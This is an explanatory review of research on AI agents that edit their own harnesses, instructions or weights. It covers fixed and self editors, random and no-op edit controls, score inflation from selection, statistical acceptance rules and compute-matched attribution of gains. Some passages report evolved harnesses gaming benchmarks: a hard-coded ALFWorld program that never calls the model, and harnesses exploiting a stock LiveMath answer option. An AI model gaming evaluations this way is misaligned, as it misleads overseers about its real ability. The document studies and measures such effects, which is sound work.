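The loop did worse with a problem that needed a specific fix. Yang and colleagues planted a fault that the agent could get past only by using a fact from an error message. The editor instead wrote its usual advice about checking one's work, and the score fell from 76.1% to 71.7%, a drop within the noise.

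In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, in eight languages, each model did all the jobs itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised its own score from 12.9% to 87.1% in C++ and from 2.9% to 82.9% in Java, so a very large gain is possible without a stronger helper. GPT-5-mini had no significant gain in any language. Yang and colleagues think a rule could have prevented few of its failures. The failure records fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't test whether a better editor would have helped.

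### Writing useful edits and profiting from them

A model can fail to improve itself because it writes poor edits or because it can't make use of good ones. To separate the two, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, filled in a much larger grid in May 2026. Let $\Delta(f,e)$ be the gain of task model $f$ when model $e$ edits its harness. They define

$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{f}\Delta(f,e), \qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f)=\max_{e}\Delta(f,e)$$

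The average is over three task models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B), and the maximum is over the same three models when they serve as editors. Seven models served as the editor. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (online tool use) and SkillsBench (86 mixed tasks).

| Benchmark | Best editor | Worst editor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-235B, +8.2 | GPT-OSS-120B, +5.9 |
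| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.6, +3.6 | Qwen3-235B, +0.6 |
| SkillsBench | Qwen3.5-9B, +3.8 | Qwen3-32B, +0.7 |

The best and worst editors never differ by more than 3.1 points, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, is the best editor on SkillsBench. Qwen3-235B raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.7% to 40.0% when it was its own editor. With Opus as the editor, it reached 38.0%, although Opus itself solves 74% of these tasks.

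Lin and colleagues describe editing ability as flat, meaning it doesn't rise with a model's ability to solve tasks. That holds up well on SWE-bench Verified, but on MCP-Atlas the average gain was only about 2 points, so a 3-point difference between editors is large by comparison. Qwen3-235B's score on MCP-Atlas fell from 25.0% to 24.3% with its own edits and rose to 29.3% with Opus's.

The experiment was also likely to understate differences between editors. Each task is scored with the harness as it stood when the agent attempted it, so the final score includes early tasks from before the editor had changed much. On two of the three benchmarks, the editor could write only "skills", which are reusable instructions for a kind of task, so programming ability gave a strong editor little advantage.

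The task models differed much more in how far they profited. The table shows each model's largest gain in points.

| Task model | SWE-bench score before editing | SWE-bench gain | MCP-Atlas gain | SkillsBench gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
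| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, models of middling ability gained the most, but the pattern is less clear on SkillsBench. Taking the best result from three editors also makes small gains look more reliable than they are. Haiku's SWE-bench score changed by −1.0, +2.4 and −0.6 points with the three editors, an average gain of about 0.3 points, but its gain is counted as 2.4.

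Lin and colleagues traced the weakest model's trouble to how it used its instructions. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus. In one case, Qwen picked the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer command, which the system rejected. When Qwen loaded a skill, it followed the guidance 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus, according to a language model that judged the records.

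Yet Qwen3-32B was a good editor for other models. On SWE-bench Verified, its edits produced an average gain of 7.8 points, slightly more than Opus's 7.4. If it had been tested only on editing its own harness, it would probably have looked like a poor editor.

### Cases where the editor's strength mattered

The differences between editors were larger when the editor had to build working software. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models up to 48 hours each to improve the harness of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The seed harness could do little more than run shell commands, and the editors could rewrite all of it. The starting score was 29.7, and the gain ranged from 6.2 points with Gemma-4-31B as editor to 16.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gain came from search tasks, for which the stronger editors built tools to find and read web pages.

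Part of that range may come from how Huang and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, judging this with harnesses that four models had written in preliminary runs. Three of those four models then took the top three places. These strong models might have ranked there anyway, but the selection could have helped them.

Huang and colleagues also tested two editors on three task models, which gives a small grid with one same-model cell.

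| Task model | Before editing | Edited by Qwen3.7-Max | Edited by GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

GLM-5.2 was the better editor in every row, and its lead was largest, at 5.7 points, when it edited itself (last row). That whole lead comes from one of the five benchmarks, where Qwen3.7-Max's edits lowered GLM-5.2's score from 73.4 to 46.9. Averaged over the other four, Qwen3.7-Max was slightly ahead. Each cell is a single run, so one bad edit, rather than any advantage in self-editing, could explain why the lead was largest in that row.

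*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) tested four models, each editing the harness it ran on. After five rounds, GLM-5.3 had gained 5.3 points on held-out tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol had gained 5.0, averaged over three runs with very similar results. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2. A stronger editor can't explain the gains, because each model edited its own harness. Selection on noisy scores can't explain them either, because the loop accepts any edited version that runs, without comparing scores.

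Luna's loss came mostly from its own edits. It added a feature that deletes old messages when a conversation gets long, and over the next three rounds it cut the text kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The agent lost track of what users had asked for and kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna mistook these longer runs for useless repetition and deleted even more. It could benefit from a good harness, since it scored 8.3 points higher with Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, than with the seed harness. A loop that checks scores would probably have rejected some of Luna's edits. Yang and colleagues' loop returns to the seed harness if no new version does at least as well on the practice tasks, which limits the harm a bad editor can do and makes weak and strong editors look more alike.

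*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) applied the same-model design to a model's weights instead of its harness. A language model carried out household tasks in a text simulation and edited its own weights between sessions. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 found that about a third of its steps were wasted because its reasoning hit a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) before it chose an action. It then identified a pattern in its internal activity linked to these long replies and changed one of its 1,184 weight arrays to counteract them. Its completion rate on held-out tasks rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, a gain of 3.6 points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.2).

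The 9B, 4B and 2B versions kept no edit, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears with scale. But the comparison is uneven, because the 27B model had four nights and kept an edit on one, while the 9B and 4B models had one night each and the 2B model solved too few tasks to start. If every night had a one in four chance of success, two models with one night each would both fail 56% of the time. The 27B model also kept no edit on its first night, so it would have failed too if it had been given only one.

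The records of those nights give the conclusion some support. The 9B model wrote its request for a test into a variable, where it had no effect, and then waited for results that never came. Of the 15 tests the 4B model ran, 14 clearly went against its edit. But the smaller models also wasted fewer steps to begin with, so they had less to gain from the same repair. Letting the 27B model edit the 9B model, and the reverse, would separate editing skill from room for improvement.

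The idea that self-improvement needs a strong model goes back at least to October 2023. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short "improver", a program that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each version of the improver by the quality of the programs it produced for a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in noisy strings of bits.

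With GPT-4 in both roles, the average score on new puzzles across five runs rose over the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%, and the average score fell, as it did with the open model Mixtral. GPT-3.5 started at 65% and GPT-4 at 61%, so a lack of room to improve can't easily explain the difference. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ideas were usually reasonable but its code was too simple or wrong. One of its strategies replaced random pieces of text, which did little harm to a short puzzle solution but ruined the longer improver.

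### What a same-model gain leaves open

A loop that uses one model in every role can still depend heavily on people. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt for all their editors, and Huang and colleagues gave theirs a fixed harness with ready-made procedures for analysing failures. Fan and colleagues told their agent which measure to tune, wrote the rule for keeping an edit, and required larger tests after the first night failed. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer substantial improvements when they described the goal in plain English instead of showing it the scoring code.

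Xu removed more of this help than most. The editor gets unsorted records and a short prompt with no guidance on where to look for problems. But Xu still limited how many lines the editor could add each round, after it filled the harness with fixes for individual tasks in trial runs without a limit.

Models also learn about human-designed harnesses from their training data, and using the same model as editor and task agent doesn't remove that knowledge. STOP is an exception because it used a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021, before most such designs existed. GPT-4 still proposed keeping several promising solutions and developing the best of them, much like a method that researchers published later, but the general technique, beam search, was already well known in computing.

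A gain made with the same model as editor and task agent also doesn't show that the editor improved. In the experiments by Yang, Lin and Huang and their colleagues, the editing program stays the same throughout, so Haiku's jump from 2.9% to 82.9% in Java came from a fixed editor.

In Xu's loop, the editor changes because it runs on the harness it has just edited. But in round 1, while the editor was still running on the seed harness, all four models added limits on long outputs and a way to shorten the conversation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the gain on five benchmarks not used in the editing came from BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The seed agent had often crashed there because search results were too long for the model to read. A capable fixed editor could have made that repair, as the unmodified editor effectively did in round 1. Xu didn't run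 a fixed-editor control, so it's unclear whether the later rounds gained anything from an improved editor.

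## Random edits and empty edits: what chance and selection produce alone

Suppose a loop makes 80 copies of an agent without changing anything, tests each copy once and reports the best score. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 7 points above the agent's true score. A loop that makes real edits gets a similar bonus on top of whatever the edits achieve. Researchers can measure this bonus by replacing the real edits with random edits, or with edits that shouldn't do anything, while keeping testing and selection the same.

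### Picking the best of many noisy scores

If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best score among $K$ equally good versions is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] = \mu + \kappa_K\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the true score and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one version, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.43 for 80. With $\sigma = 3$, 80 versions therefore give 7.3 points of inflation. Going from 16 versions to 80 adds only 2 of those points. The size of the test matters more, because four times as many tasks roughly halve $\sigma$, and the inflation with it.

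Retesting the winner on new tasks removes the inflation. The winner came first partly because chance raised its score, and in the second test chance is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The second score is therefore right on average, as long as nobody uses it to choose again. If researchers retest five finalists and report the best result, some of the inflation comes back.

When the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of $s$ and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the real fraction of the lead is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$ on average. With $s$ and $\sigma$ both at 3 points, the best of 80 versions would score 10.3 points above the average version on average, and half of that lead would remain on a fresh test.

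Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured score inflation in loops where small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. When the loop used the same 16 questions throughout to choose between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but any single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points.

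The same thing happens on a smaller scale in careful experiments. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights for five rounds. The model gained 2.50 points on the 500 questions used to choose which edits to keep and 1.45 points on 500 others. One accepted edit had gained 0.10 points, or two answers out of 2,000.

A fresh test can reverse a comparison with random search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares CMA-ES, an algorithm that samples new candidates near good earlier ones, with random sampling in a search for reward functions. During the search, CMA-ES's best score was 0.707 and random sampling's was 0.610. With fresh random seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random finalists scored higher, leaving the CMA-ES winner at 0.596 and the random-sampling winner at 0.632. Selection on noisy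 scores explains why the CMA-ES scores fell but not why the random-sampling scores rose, so the new seeds may also have suited the random finalists better.

Testing only the selected version on new questions gives little evidence about whether the agent's edits help. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Sneha and colleagues (2026) trained three updated versions of a small model in each run and tested all of them on separate questions. In their main comparison, the average version was 0.69 points worse than the original model and the selected version was 0.02 points better, so selection offset the slight harm that the updates did on average.

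### A model that edits its own weights

Ling, Zhong and colleagues ran a full random-edit control in November 2026 (*Self-WSP*). Their editor is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small language model that changes its own weights. It gets a list of 318 weight arrays, picks one or two, and reads some of their values and statistics. It then fills in a form to specify a block of numbers and an operation, such as setting the block to zero or multiplying it by −0.5.

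A program applies the edit to a copy of the model, and the copy answers two batches of 32 practice questions. The copy replaces the model if it gets at least one more answer right in total and does no worse on either batch. The edited model then proposes the next edit. A run has three rounds, with up to 4, 6 and 12 valid edits. Ling and colleagues ran the loop 24 times, used separate validation questions to pick the best models, and tested those on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). They did the same for MATH500 (harder competition problems).

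In the control, a sampler that calls no model fills in the form by choosing the array, position, block size and operation at random. The same code then applies and tests the result. Each random run makes exactly as many valid edits per round as the self-editing run it is paired with. This matching matters because 69% of the model's proposals were invalid, mostly for repeating an earlier edit or rescaling a whole array, and self-editing runs often ended before using their full allowance. Ling and colleagues therefore also gave the sampler the full allowance, which was about twice the matched number of edits on GSM8K and 1.7 times on MATH.

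| Best model | GSM8K | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no edits | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Model edits itself | 31.9% | 17.3% |
| Random edits, matched budget | 32.8% | no improvement |
| Best single random edit | 22.3% | 14.0% |

Random edits did as well as the model's own on GSM8K. On MATH500, it took the larger budget for random edits to produce a model that scored 13.6%, and a second attempt with that budget and a wider choice of multipliers reached only 7.5%. A second batch of self-editing runs reached 17.7%. The model's edits therefore seem somewhat better than random ones on the harder problems, although each of these figures is the score of a single best model.

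Ling and colleagues also ran a fixed editor, in which the model with its original weights proposed every edit. On average it did about as well as the other two, so there is no sign that the edited models became better editors.

The largest gains in the study have no random-edit control. When the list of arrays followed the order of the model's layers and the practice batches were larger, self-editing reached 61.0% on GSM8K, and 62.2% after continued editing. The order of the list seems to have caused the gains. The share of valid edits that fell in the first layer rose from 3% with a shuffled list to 62% with an ordered one. All 15 of the best models from the ordered runs had changes in the same array of 16 numbers, which controls how quickly the first layer forgets earlier text. A sampler that picks arrays uniformly would choose that one only about twice in 24 full runs, so a fairer control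 would favour the first layer as strongly as the model did.

Choosing the best runs also inflated the results. Ling and colleagues picked six ordered runs per dataset in advance and tested them all regardless of outcome. These runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K, about half the best model's gain.

### How often one random edit helps

Ling and colleagues tested random edits without any selection by applying 352 of them to the original model, one at a time, and scoring each result on 128 questions. They measured the noise by rerunning the unedited model on the same questions about 45 times. On GSM8K, 24 edits scored above the middle 90% of those reruns, and 78 scored below it. If none of the edits had any effect, about 18 would land on each side by chance, so many of the 24 apparent improvements were probably luck. After a second round of scoring on 512 more questions, the best edit,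 which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, still reached 22.3% on the test.

The random edits also provide a baseline for judging a skilled editor's work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had earlier made two edits to the same small model. With the first, which sets 256 columns of an array to zero, the model scores 22.0% on GSM8K, no better than with the best random edit. With the second, which removes a direction that GPT-6 computed from the model's internal activity, it scores 66.9%, which, unlike the first result, is hard to explain without a skilled editor.

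Random edits do so well here because the model has an unusual fault. On about 90% of the questions, it gets stuck repeating itself and never finishes its answer, so almost anything that breaks the repetition raises the score. An agent whose failures have many different causes would probably gain much less from random edits.

### What makes a random edit fair

Usable random edits are harder to generate for a program than for a model's weights, because most random changes to code break it. If one random edit in a hundred left a coding agent working, 80 attempts would produce about one working agent to choose from, compared with about 40 in the full Darwin Gödel Machine run. The random run would perform much worse, but the difference would show only that a language model can write code that runs.

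Counting only valid edits, as Ling and colleagues did, solves part of this problem. For code, the sampler could keep drawing until it had as many working agents as the real loop, though that might take very many draws. It would take less computation to reuse edits that a model wrote for other agents and apply them at random. Those edits would be competent code unrelated to the failures of the agent that receives them. They should also be about as large as the real edits, since the largest random edits in Self-WSP did the most damage.

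Another solution is to draw random edits from a list of settings that all work. Matteo Saponati did this in *research loops and self-improvement* (May 2026), where coding agents try to improve a program that trains a small language model. The agents edit the training program, not themselves, but the loop has the same form. It keeps a change if the trained model predicts text better. In the random condition, a policy with no language model changes one training setting to a random value at each step. Saponati ran each condition ten times.

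GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark beat the random policy, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than random. Ten repeats make this much stronger evidence than one run of each. But the random policy could change only settings, while the two successful agents also redesigned parts of the model, so their lead may come partly from having more kinds of changes available.

Results elsewhere are mixed too. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) compares an agent with random architecture search on three kinds of data. The agent searched significantly better on chemical formulas, but not on ordinary text or proteins. On the chemical formulas, an agent that could only tune settings did better still. Random choices are also fairly easy to beat. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) gave nine methods 24 hours each on a similar training task.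 Conventional optimisation algorithms beat language-model agents when both chose from the same settings. An agent that could rewrite the code came closer but lost to the best conventional method.

Saponati later reversed the control by keeping the agents and making the score random. Each experiment returned a fixed number plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, whatever the agent had done. Over 50 experiments, noise alone would make the best score appear to improve by about 0.045 on average. Some agents remarked that the results were noisy, but none worked out that the score was meaningless.

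### Edits that should change nothing

A no-op edit measures how much a score moves when an edit has no useful content. In his second study, He made ten variants of each starting version of the instructions that differed only in whitespace, such as extra spaces or line breaks, so the model received the same words as slightly different tokens. He scored the variants on 240 held-out questions.

| Model | Largest loss from whitespace | Largest gain from whitespace |
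| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.4 points (1 question) | +1.7 points (4 questions) |
| Phi-4-mini | −1.7 points (4 questions) | +4.2 points (10 questions) |

A loop that tried these variants on Phi-4-mini and kept the best would show a 4.2-point gain from changing a few spaces, which is at least as large as many published gains from a single edit.

Rerunning the unchanged agent would not have revealed this. When He repeated the same prompts on 180 questions, 178 results stayed the same. Repeating a test measures only the randomness between runs, while a real edit also changes the text the model reads. A lucky whitespace variant might well keep its advantage when retested on the same questions, so only new questions can show that the advantage came from luck.

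### Stricter rules for keeping an edit

Most loops keep an edit whenever the score goes up, a rule called greedy acceptance. In Self-WSP's runs with the shuffled list, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on the validation questions. Two studies from 2026 replace greedy acceptance with a statistical test.

In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested greedy acceptance on small Qwen models whose prompts another model edits. Each loop reused the same 40 problems to decide whether to keep an edit. A decision to keep an edit counted as a false commit if accuracy did not rise on a separate set of 120 problems that the loop never used.

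In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. Greedy acceptance kept about three edits per run on GSM8K, and 30% to 42% of them were false commits. The other experiment had no large improvement to find, and the model's answers varied at random. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false. Many of the false commits were harmless. The largest model lost no accuracy even though all its commits were false, while the smallest lost 4.9 points. The false-commit rates are approximate because 120 problems are too few to reliably detect a small real gain.

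PACE, the proposed replacement, runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It then uses a betting test like the one He applied to the DGM's logs. The gambler bets half of their money on each remaining problem, so the total is multiplied by 1.5 if only the new version solved it and by 0.5 if only the old version did. The loop accepts the edit as soon as the starting dollar has grown to $20, so a version that is no better has at most a 5% chance of being accepted.

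In the first experiment, PACE accepted the one real improvement in every run and nothing else. In the second, it accepted less than one edit per run. However, it misses small gains. Reaching 20 dollars takes at least eight wins, even with no losses, so if each of the 40 problems counts once, an edit has to raise the score on them by at least 20 percentage points. The 5% limit also applies to each edit separately, so a loop that tries 100 useless edits could still accept about five.

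SAGE, published in September, adds a penalty for breaking tasks that the agent could already do. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, count the wins $w$ (tasks that only the new version solves) and the losses $\ell$ (tasks that only the old version solves). The loop accepts an edit if it passes three checks. The wins must outweigh the losses when each loss counts $\lambda$ times, the losses must stay below a set share of the tasks that the old version solved, and the following probability must be small:

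$$p = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\!\left(w+\ell,\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right) \ge w\right]$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the chance of getting at least $w$ heads in $w+\ell$ tosses of a fair coin. With $\lambda = 2$, the coin comes up heads two thirds of the time, so the new version needs a higher share of wins to pass. The table applies the rules to three records, with a 5% threshold for SAGE.

| Wins and losses | Greedy | PACE | SAGE with $\lambda = 1$ |
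| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 3 | accept | reject | reject ($p = 0.36$) |
| 5 and 0 | accept | reject ($7.59) | accept ($p = 0.03$) |
| 8 and 0 | accept | accept ($25.63) | accept ($p = 0.004$) |

Wang and colleagues tested SAGE with four models on five benchmarks, using an optimiser that edits an agent's written instructions. SAGE had the highest final score in all 20 combinations and beat greedy acceptance by 8.7 points on average. Comparing results task by task, without the significance test, accounted for 6.2 of those points. Accepted edits also broke fewer solved tasks in 19 of the 20 combinations, partly because the rule rejects edits that break too many. Wang and colleagues report one score per combination, with no margin of error.

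It's still unclear how much stricter acceptance rules help over a whole run. In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang found that the alternatives they tested did not beat greedy acceptance. They suggest that greedy loops may partly correct themselves. Once a version is accepted with a score inflated by luck, later versions must beat that score on the same questions, which would block some bad edits and also some good ones.

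A random edit that helps would pass PACE or SAGE just as a well-reasoned one would, so an acceptance rule doesn't show where the good edits came from. A random-edit control is still necessary, and it should use the same acceptance rule as the agent's run.

### Running the loop again in a different order

The order of the tasks can also produce or destroy a gain. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (August 2026), Ye, Li and colleagues reran two methods in which an agent writes lessons for itself after each task in a series. Neither method selects versions by score. Ye and colleagues ran each setting three times on web-browsing benchmarks with GPT-5-mini.

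On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, the agent solved 54.8% without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, the more recent of the two methods. That gain of 1.5 points could easily be chance ($p = 0.23$). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent scored 4.5 points lower with ReasoningBank than without memory.

The benchmark's usual task order runs roughly from easy to hard. The agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks, but fewer than 40% after about the 150th. The order is in effect a curriculum, though probably an unintended one. An agent that keeps lessons starts with tasks it can mostly solve, so its early lessons are more likely to be sound.

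Memory also made the results less repeatable. Variation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues traced some of this variation to bad lessons that the agent carried into later tasks. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with a formula for the shortest path over the Earth's surface. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method and used it again. The earlier in a run this happened, the more often the agent reused the method.

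Some of the bad lessons came from missing information. The model that wrote them wasn't told, for example, that the agent could only use a browser, so it recommended programming interfaces the agent couldn't access. Ye and colleagues gave the model the scoring criteria, the website's error messages and clearer instructions. In one shuffled order, this raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%, still 2 points below the agent with no memory.

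## Giving the original agent the same amount of computation

A gain can persist on fresh tasks and exceed the gain from random edits just because the new agent uses more computation on each task. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving any task, and an edit lets it make three independent attempts and submit one that works. Its success rate rises to $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. That is almost as large as the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, and its best agent also writes up to three solutions and picks one.

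Real agents gain less than this from extra attempts, because they solve some tasks nearly every time and others never, and they can't always tell which attempt worked. To measure the effect of extra attempts, researchers can give the seed agent the same number of attempts as the evolved agent. If the seed agent then catches up, the loop's only useful change was to add attempts, which a person could have done by changing a setting.

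The controls need to match both the computation the finished agent uses on each task and the computation the search used to write edits and test versions. For the first, the control is a seed agent that uses as much computation per task. For the second, the control uses the same total on something simpler, such as more attempts at the test tasks or many independent edits of the seed agent. Running two loops for the same number of rounds matches neither amount; the DGM's two main runs, for example, differed in cost by $12,000.

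Evolved agents tend to cost more to run. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved 16 agents with four methods, including Hyperagents, and ran each agent eight times on every task. Eleven agents became more reliable than their seed agents, and eight of those 11 cost more per attempt. But one of the eight still solved more tasks than its seed agent for less money in total. On 97 banking tasks, it solved 56.7% at least once in four attempts, while its seed agent solved 54.6% in eight. Evolution can also make an agent cheaper. The agents in *HarnessFlow* (2026) cost an average of $0.23 per task, against $0.40 to $0.56 for human-engineered harnesses running on the same model, so higher spending can't explain any advantage they have over those harnesses.

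### Dividing a gain into three parts

In October 2026, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, proposed a way to measure how much of a gain comes from computation. It uses four versions of the harness. $H_0$ is the seed harness and $\hat H$ the evolved one. $H_0^{\text{scale}}$ is the seed harness run with as much computation per task as $\hat H$ uses, for example by taking a majority vote over ten answers if $\hat H$ makes ten times as many model calls. $\hat H^{\text{neutral}}$ is the evolved harness without any rules that exploit quirks of the benchmark. If $S$ is the score on the tasks used in the search, then

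$$\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(H_0)}_{\text{total gain}}=\underbrace{S(H_0^{\text{scale}})-S(H_0)}_{T}+\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})}_{O}+\underbrace{S(\hat H^{\text{neutral}})-S(H_0^{\text{scale}})}_{G}$$

$T$ is the gain from extra computation, $O$ is the gain from overfitting to the benchmark, and $G$ is the remaining gain. An AI agent reads the evolved code and proposes how to match the computation and which rules to disable. A person reviews both proposals.

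Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of a task model, a benchmark and one of three systems. Meta-Harness rewrites the harness's code, SkillOpt revises only written instructions, and AHE edits prompts, tools, skills and memory. Claude Opus 4.8 made the edits in every combination, and in AHE it also did the tasks. The gain was statistically significant in 21 combinations. The table shows the average share for those 21 on each benchmark.

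| Benchmark | Combinations | Overfitting ($O$) | Extra computation ($T$) | Remainder ($G$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

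The overall averages are a poor guide to any one benchmark. Overfitting looks so dominant because 13 of the 21 combinations come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. Extra computation explained most of the gain on CREATE and very little on the other benchmarks.

CREATE rewards a large pool of good answers, so an agent can score higher by calling the model more often. The agent that Meta-Harness evolved for Claude Haiku 4.5 makes 20 calls per question, and the seed harness recovered 49% of that agent's gain when given the same computation. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the seed harness with matched computation beat the evolved one. SkillOpt couldn't change the number of calls, and neither of its CREATE runs produced a significant gain.

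One SWE-bench result is small enough to work through in whole tasks. Meta-Harness raised Qwen3-4B's score by 27.1 points on 48 search tasks, which is 13 tasks. The seed harness's score counted a task as solved if either of two attempts passed. The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls, so Ding and colleagues gave the seed harness a third attempt, and it solved three more tasks. They then disabled a rule in the evolved harness that warned the agent when its change added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more. This rule came from the search tasks, where most correct repairs were short, and without it the evolved harness lost three tasks. The other seven came from more general changes, such as telling the agent when a command hadn't modified any file. In percentages,

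$$T=\tfrac{3}{13}=23\%,\qquad O=\tfrac{3}{13}=23\%,\qquad G=\tfrac{7}{13}=54\%$$

These shares involve some judgement. Most bug fixes are short, so a reviewer could reasonably have left the patch-size rule in place. The split also depends on which harness's budget the control changes. Ding and colleagues raised the seed harness's budget, but they could equally have cut the evolved harness's budget to match the seed's. The two approaches would give different splits if a better harness makes better use of extra attempts.

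Ding and colleagues treat $G$ as an upper limit on general improvement, since the audit may miss some overfitting. Luck in choosing the best of many versions can also inflate $G$. In two SWE-bench combinations, all of the gain was counted as $G$, but the evolved harness did worse than the seed harness on held-out tasks.

Matching computation doesn't expose every misleading gain. For the smallest ALFWorld model, Meta-Harness produced a 503-line program that never calls the language model and instead follows fixed recipes and a table of where objects usually are. This agent uses less computation than the seed agent and solved 93.3% of the held-out games, so it would have passed both a compute-matched control and a held-out test. On LiveMath, all three systems found that a stock answer option saying a stronger result can be proven was correct whenever it appeared. It appeared in 21 of the 35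 search questions and 53 of the 124 test questions.

The three AHE runs are the closest to self-improvement, because the same model edited the harness and did the tasks. There was no gain on SWE-bench, and the LiveMath gain came entirely from the stock option. The CREATE score rose by 6.9 points, but the seed harness gained 5.1 points when given three calls per question. The evolved harness averaged 2.46 calls, so this comparison somewhat favored the seed harness. Even so, little of Opus's gain from editing its own harness required a better design.

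### Four ways to spend five attempts

Ding and colleagues matched only the computation used to run the finished agent. In July 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, which allowed every method five attempts per task, including those made during the search. (This is a different team from the ones behind SAGE and *Beneath the Surface*.) They tested three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged two runs.

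In parallel sampling, the seed agent makes five independent attempts. In sequential refinement, each attempt starts from a summary of the previous one. Neither method changes the harness. In harness evolution, which used AHE, an editor writes one new harness for all tasks after each round, and the agent attempts every task once with each version. The fourth method, which Wang and colleagues call harness scaling, revises the harness separately for each task after each attempt.

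They ran the comparison with and without access to the tests that decide whether a solution is correct. Without the tests, the agent must submit one answer, and in parallel sampling, the model chooses which attempt to submit. When the agent has access to the tests, it learns whether each attempt passed, and the last column counts a task as solved if any attempt passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
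| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed agent, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Task-specific harness changes | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution came last of the four methods in both columns. With tests, its 3-point deficit against parallel sampling comes from the weakest model, GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 64.6% with harness evolution and 74.1% with parallel sampling. Harness evolution was 2 points ahead with GPT-5.4 and 2 points behind with Claude Opus 4.6. The results give no reason to prefer harness evolution on this benchmark, but they don't show that it is generally worse.

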